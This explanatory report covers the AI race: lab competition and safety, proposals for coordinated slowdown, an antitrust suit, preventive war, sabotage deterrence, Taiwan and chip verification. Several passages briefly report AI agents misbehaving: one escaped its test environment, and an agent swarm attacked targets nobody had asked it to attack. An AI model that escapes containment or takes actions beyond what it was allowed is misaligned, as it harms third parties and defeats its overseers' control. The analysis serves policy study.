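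In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several labs also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

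Companies in a close race do sometimes stop. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and Fortune reported a second pause later that month. OpenAI says the first pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic held back its Mythos model in spring 2026, when the index still showed OpenAI in front. The simple model, in which a tiny lead leaves almost no room for safety, therefore underestimates what one company will do after a serious scare, though these pauses don't show whether a company would accept a year's delay.

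### When another company takes the lead

When one company overtakes another, both the size of the lead and how careful the leader is may change. These changes can have opposite effects on safety.

Suppose a new kind of AI carries a 30 percent chance of disaster if its developer does no extra safety work, and each month of this work lowers that chance by five percentage points. The old leader is six months ahead and spends half its lead on safety.

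| Who leads | Lead | Share of lead spent on safety | Safety work | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old leader | 6 months | Half | 3 months | 15% |
| More careful company, close race | 2 months | All | 2 months | 20% |
| More careful company, clear lead | 5 months | All | 5 months | 5% |
| Less careful company, large lead | 8 months | A quarter | 2 months | 20% |

The more careful company spends every spare month on safety, but in a close race it has too few, so the risk rises from 15 to 20 percent. With a five-month lead, it reduces the risk to 5 percent. It needs a lead of at least three months to do as well as the company it replaced. A less careful company can increase the risk even with a larger lead than the old leader had.

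The displaced company will also react, and if it responds as the trailing players in the experiment did, it may drop its precautions to get back in front. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of overtaking the careful company with the five-month lead, and would then do only one month of safety work, for a 25 percent risk. The overall risk becomes 11 percent instead of 5, which is still lower than under the old leader, but by a smaller margin.

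The new leader may be less careful, because skipping precautions is one way to get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may get to superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier now, so cost probably keeps out some of the most reckless.

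When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June 2026, the race was already tight, and by October the two shared first place. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company. If it is, the example suggests that its caution would have helped much less than it would have with a clear lead.

### Slowing down on purpose

A company that slows down alone gives up its lead. In September 2026, the heads of the leading labs began publicly arguing for slowing down together.

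OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said, according to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared standards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress was speeding up drastically. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

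He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

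Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. His November essay outlines legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

How much the extra time would improve safety is a matter of judgement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing superintelligence at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The paper represents this regime as a 12-month pause during which computing power stops growing,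 so each month of the pause lowers the risk by about three percentage points on average. It presents these numbers as scenario inputs, not estimates. If chips kept accumulating during a real pause, developers could move faster once it ended, and the pause might reduce the risk by less.

### Agreeing on what to limit

Labs can't hold each other to a limit without a shared way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. The loss in the scaling laws described earlier is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI published its own scores, although Pachocki noted that competitors would then see more clearly where the company stood.

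Eight days later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

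Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Labs could game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

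OpenAI's history supports that objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and reasoning models. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of that progress. Scores have improved a lot since GPT-5.2, so the measure may be more useful now. Mowshowitz also notes that labs split text into fragments differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

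### Who gains from a slowdown?

A coordinated slowdown could entrench the leading companies, depending on what the rule limits. Suppose a follower is four months behind and a speed limit halves everyone's pace. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower now needs eight months to close it, so the time lead has doubled. A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, because the leader stops there and the follower catches up four months later. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling, while Amodei's includes a speed limit.

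Even under a ceiling, the largest labs could keep adding chips, customers and cash, and be first to move when the ceiling rose. A newcomer would also have to pay for evaluators and safety tests before it had much income. But a newcomer aiming at a fixed ceiling wouldn't have to match a budget that grows every year.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police its own pace. He observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf still agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. A slowdown agreed between the largest labs could weaken that competition.

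*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, so a leader that slows down may give up less than it fears. This depends on the follower noticing the slowdown and wanting to slow down as well.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies agreed to slow development when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

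Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

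The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough, and public statements of support may only show that four executives had the same opinion. If there was an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the court rejected engineers' claim that they could ban competitive bidding because such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

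In the race models, a company that slows down alone may simply hand the lead to a rival, whereas an agreement to slow down could make all the companies safer. Antitrust law lets a company slow down alone but makes such an agreement legally risky. A government could remove most of that risk by setting the limits itself, because the companies would then not need an agreement with one another.

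## Conflict between states when the lead shifts

A shift in the AI lead could cause a war in two ways. A follower might attack because it expects the leader's advantage to become decisive, or a leader might attack because it expects the follower to overtake it. Political scientists call both cases preventive war, because the attacker is the state that expects to be weaker later.

A leading state that pulls further ahead gives the follower a reason to attack. If the leader slows down instead, by choice or through some failure, the follower loses much of that reason, but the leader may gain a reason to attack the follower.

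### Why a deal can fail

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement should leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

Secrecy is one reason states go to war instead of compromising. In 1904, Japanese leaders knew far more about Russia's forces in East Asia than Russian leaders knew about Japan's. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan couldn't correct this mistake by explaining how it planned to win, since that would have made winning harder.

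War can also break out when neither side is hiding anything. In what is called a commitment problem, a rising state may promise not to use its later strength against a declining one, but no higher authority can enforce that promise.

Suppose two states divide stakes worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it wins a share p1 of the stakes in both periods, and the war costs it c per period. If it waits, the rising state can give it everything in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is p2 − c. The declining state therefore prefers war now if:

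2(p1 − c) > 1 + (p2 − c)

With p1 at 0.8 and c at 0.1, its choice depends on how far its strength will fall:

| Share it would win later (p2) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Fights |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Waits |

Even in the first row, both sides would prefer some deals to war. If war also costs the rising state 0.1 per period, it expects only 0.2 from fighting. If a deal gave the declining state 1 now and 0.6 later, the declining state would get 1.6 instead of 1.4, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the declining state knows in advance that the rising state could cut the 0.6 to 0.1 in the second period.

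The speed of the shift matters because the rising state can compensate its rival for a small loss of power but not for a large, sudden one. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version of his model, where the states care about the future almost as much as the present, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning leads to war if the war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, but no shift is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half of them.

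The declining state's choice also depends on how long the new balance of power will last. In the last row of the table, the state waits when the contest has two periods. If the contest has four, fighting now is worth 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, and waiting is worth 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, so the state fights. A follower that thinks it will soon catch up again is easier to reassure than one that expects to stay behind permanently.

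In a pre-emptive war, unlike a preventive one, a state attacks because whoever strikes first has the advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Suppose a state would win 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent if it struck second, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. The state would need at least 60 percent of the stakes to leave its rival alone, and the rival would need at least 50 percent, so no division could satisfy both. If AI made surprise attacks on military networks much more effective, it could create this problem even between two states whose long-term strength wasn't changing.

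### Narrow leads and wide ones

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a narrow or a wide lead is more dangerous. In power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state, and a wide lead keeps the peace because the challenger would lose. Robert Gilpin developed a related theory in 1981 and paid more attention to the dominant state, which might choose preventive war while it is still ahead.

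Balance-of-power theorists such as Kenneth Waltz think a large imbalance of power is more dangerous than rough equality. Other states cannot restrain one that is far stronger than they are, whereas rough equality makes attack risky for everyone. The commitment problem depends more on how fast power is shifting than on which state has the most.

| Situation | Power-transition theory | Balance-of-power theory | Commitment problem |
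|---|---|---|---|
| Leader far ahead, lead steady | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| Leader and follower level, neither gaining | Dangerous if the follower is dissatisfied | Safe | Safe |
| Follower catching up quickly | Increasingly dangerous | Increasingly safe | Leader may attack |
| Leader pulling away quickly | Increasingly safe | Increasingly dangerous | Follower may attack |

The best-known historical evidence is Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war.

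Critics object to how Allison chose and described his cases. He says he tried to include every one, but deciding which states were rising and which were ruling takes judgement. His list omits China's economy overtaking Japan's in 2010, for example, which happened without a war. If he had missed 16 peaceful cases, the share that ended in war would fall from 75 to 37.5 percent. He also counts the Pacific war of 1941 as a Japanese challenge to the United States, although Japan's economy was far smaller and wasn't about to overtake America's. Neither of his two cases since 1945 ended in war.

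Germany before the First World War can be described as rising relative to Britain or declining relative to Russia. Allison treats the war as Germany's challenge to Britain. Joseph Nye points out that German leaders also feared Russia's growing power, which would make Germany a declining state attacking before it was too late. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

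Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Organski and Jacek Kugler reported in 1980 that the strongest states had fought one another only when one was overtaking another, but half of the ten such cases stayed peaceful. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising, although Fearon's and Powell's models imply that a rising state should wait. The years after 1991 fit balance-of-power theory poorly, because the United States had no equal and no great powers fought each other. Nuclear weapons may explain that peace better than any of these theories.

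These cases show that war isn't inevitable when one state overtakes another, but they are a poor guide to how likely war would be in a contest over AI. Past transitions usually took decades, while America's average lead over China in AI is about seven months. By Powell's reasoning, a faster shift is more dangerous, but only if a lead in AI turns into military power just as fast.

### Deterrence by sabotage

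In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage so that none can use AI to dominate the rest. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Such a project is also easier to attack than to protect, and possible methods range from covert interference to missile strikes. A state that expects others to disable its project has little reason to seek dominance. They believe this situation already exists and that states only need to recognise it, without a treaty.

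*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states must work to maintain deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. It recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, put large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. It also recommends that they agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

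The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but MAIM requires a state to attack first, with incomplete information, when a rival's research crosses a line that nobody has defined.

A threat to respond in kind may not deter the follower, either. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's better ones, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the follower might not believe it. Mueller's essay appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, and cites Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND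 commentary on MAIM.

Other critics want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster over winning the race. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would start with trade penalties and rewards. He would allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases, but only against a state that had broken well-defined safety and security standards.

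RAND researchers quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attack would achieve too little to be worthwhile. In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody can safely seek dominance. Strong defences make an attack on the leader less tempting, but they also remove a check on what the leader can do.

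The leading country is more vulnerable to attack if its capability is concentrated in one project. If an attack had a 50 percent chance of disabling a single project, independent attacks on three equally good projects would have a 12.5 percent chance of disabling all three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another, so a successful attack on one of them wouldn't remove the American lead. A single national project would also be a more tempting target, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues warn against building one.

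Sabotage may also only delay the leader. If a follower were seven months behind and set every leading lab back three months, it would still be four months behind and would have to attack again, this time against an alert and angry rival.

### What a rival can see

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in 2014 that the threat of preventive war can deter a state from preparing a large shift in power if its rival can see the preparations. If the rival can't see them, the state may be tempted to work in secret, and the rival may attack a programme that doesn't exist. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

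A state can see only part of a rival's AI progress from outside. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether researchers have found a much better training method. Even METR's staff, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, were unsure how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, yet it would have to judge whether the rival was months away from a decisive advantage.

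Scholars disagree about whether faster progress would help. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge one another. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous because it leaves less time for safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but the companies and governments involved have strong reasons for secrecy.

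The follower might not want to attack even if it could see everything the leader was doing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments for and against MAIM, lists as its first premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may instead be content to let America reach AGI first, and then to copy it and put it to better use. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If China planned to copy American research, it would have good reason to spy on American labs but not to destroy them.

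### Nuclear weapons

Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to produce the kind of shift in power that would justify a preventive attack. To be safe from a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to destroy all the rival's weapons in one strike or intercept nearly all of them.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a full rehearsal. The defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random, and no computer can predict a random choice made in private. Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a country whose missiles are blocked can look for another way to deliver a bomb.

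Economic dominance wouldn't solve the problem either. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. In the two-period example, if war did more than 0.3 of damage per period to the declining state, that state would rather wait, even if it expected to get nothing later. A nuclear war would do far more damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation, though neither capability has been demonstrated. A country could also gain a large advantage from cyberweapons or drones without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their nuclear forces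 with a costly and perhaps dangerous arms race.

Nuclear weapons are much less useful for deterring small or secret attacks. Mueller argues that below some level of damage, a threat of nuclear retaliation isn't believable, and nobody knows exactly where that level is. Retaliation of any kind is hard when the victim can't prove who was responsible.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so these attacks are weak evidence that either would bomb the other's data centres.

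### Would a leader attack to stay ahead?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely. It finds that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

An attack by the state with the monopoly may be more dangerous than one by a follower, because the stronger state would lose less by attacking and be more likely to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* pays more attention to attacks by followers, so it may miss the more dangerous case.

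The closest historical parallel ended peacefully. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed doing so. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they let China build its bomb. These cases show that a leader may accept losing a monopoly, but not that it would do so if it thought the next holder could dominate it completely.

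*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reaches the same conclusion as the RAND working paper. According to Clark, the RAND researchers consider four things:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to adapt.

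*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to AI and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. It differs from RAND's assessment mostly in how seriously it takes the possibility that one state will develop superintelligence first.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons but a president or general secretary thinks he is wrong, the danger of an attack remains. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials can't prepare for AI unless they understand how powerful it could become, but understanding this may make them more willing to use force.

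If only American companies slowed down, China would have less to fear from them. But American officials who believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world might then consider attacking China's AI projects. A verified slowdown in both countries would give neither side this motive, because neither would expect to fall behind.

### Taiwan

A war or disaster in Taiwan could weaken the AI leader even if its cause had nothing to do with AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and dominates advanced packaging. Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019, according to the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona too.

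Short interruptions have done little harm. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its chipmaking equipment running again within ten hours. A blockade, however, could last for months, and an invasion might destroy the factories.

Without Taiwan's chip output, the United States would lose the ability to extend its lead in AI compute well before it lost the lead, because chips already in use would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If America's stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need nearly three years to catch up. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's output is still small.

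That could still tempt a follower that feared what the leader would do with its next few years of chips. Powell describes a related problem in disputes over things that are a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives one up is weaker in the next dispute and may have to concede more. Taiwan's chip factories could have a similar effect, but an invader couldn't count on running them, because they depend on imported machines and materials, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work.

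China also uses chips from Taiwan, which gives it a reason to keep the factories safe. American export controls weaken that reason, because the fewer of these chips China can buy, the less it loses if production stops.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. This would protect it from a crisis in Taiwan, though it might give America less reason to defend the island. Mueller notes that if a war over Taiwan began, either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its economy or armed forces.

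### Making restraint believable

If a lead is dangerous because of the commitment problem, the leader could try to solve that problem by proving that it won't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI made this easy.

A leading state can't easily show good intentions by making a sacrifice in advance. A leader that secretly plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one does, so it would make the same sacrifice. A public promise works better if breaking it would harm the leader. But voters may not punish their government for cheating an enemy, and a country powerful enough to ignore everyone else may not care about its reputation.

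Patell and Guest find a deposit that the leader would lose if it broke its word more promising. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous. It might also become less important as the economy grows, since a deposit worth 10 percent of today's economy would be worth only 1 percent of an economy ten times as large.

Even a sincere promise may not last, because governments change, and power may change the people who hold it. An adversary therefore has to judge both what American leaders want now and what their successors would want with far more power.

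The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible, which the United States could try to do by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help with it. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and an AI that only did harmless-looking research might still invent something that made domination possible. Adversaries would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI systems, which might require them to track large numbers of chips inside the country.

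Patell and Guest don't think American assurances need to be perfect. Adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will gain one, or that America would use it against them. Suppose an adversary gives each of these claims a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. It then sees a 12.5 percent chance that all three are true. If American assurances lower its estimate for the third claim to 20 percent, the total falls to 5 percent, which may be low enough to make war look like the greater risk.

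Special hardware might help with verification. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done without revealing everything about it, or it could enforce agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same chip, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor and a tamper-resistant casing around both.

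Inspectors would also need to check that nobody had altered the chips during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of about one finished device in every thousand, with the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, perhaps limited to part of that sample. The chance that the sample includes an altered device depends on how many there are:

| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors pick at least one |
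|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This would work fairly well against a secret project that needed thousands of altered chips, but by itself it would be almost useless against someone who wanted to copy a powerful model out of the system, which might take only one altered chip.

Timing is another difficulty. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could need several years of development, while OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chips without the secure processors would also remain in use. If the world's AI compute kept growing about two and a half times a year, these older chips would still provide about a sixth of the total two years after all new chips had the processors, and governments would have to track them another way.
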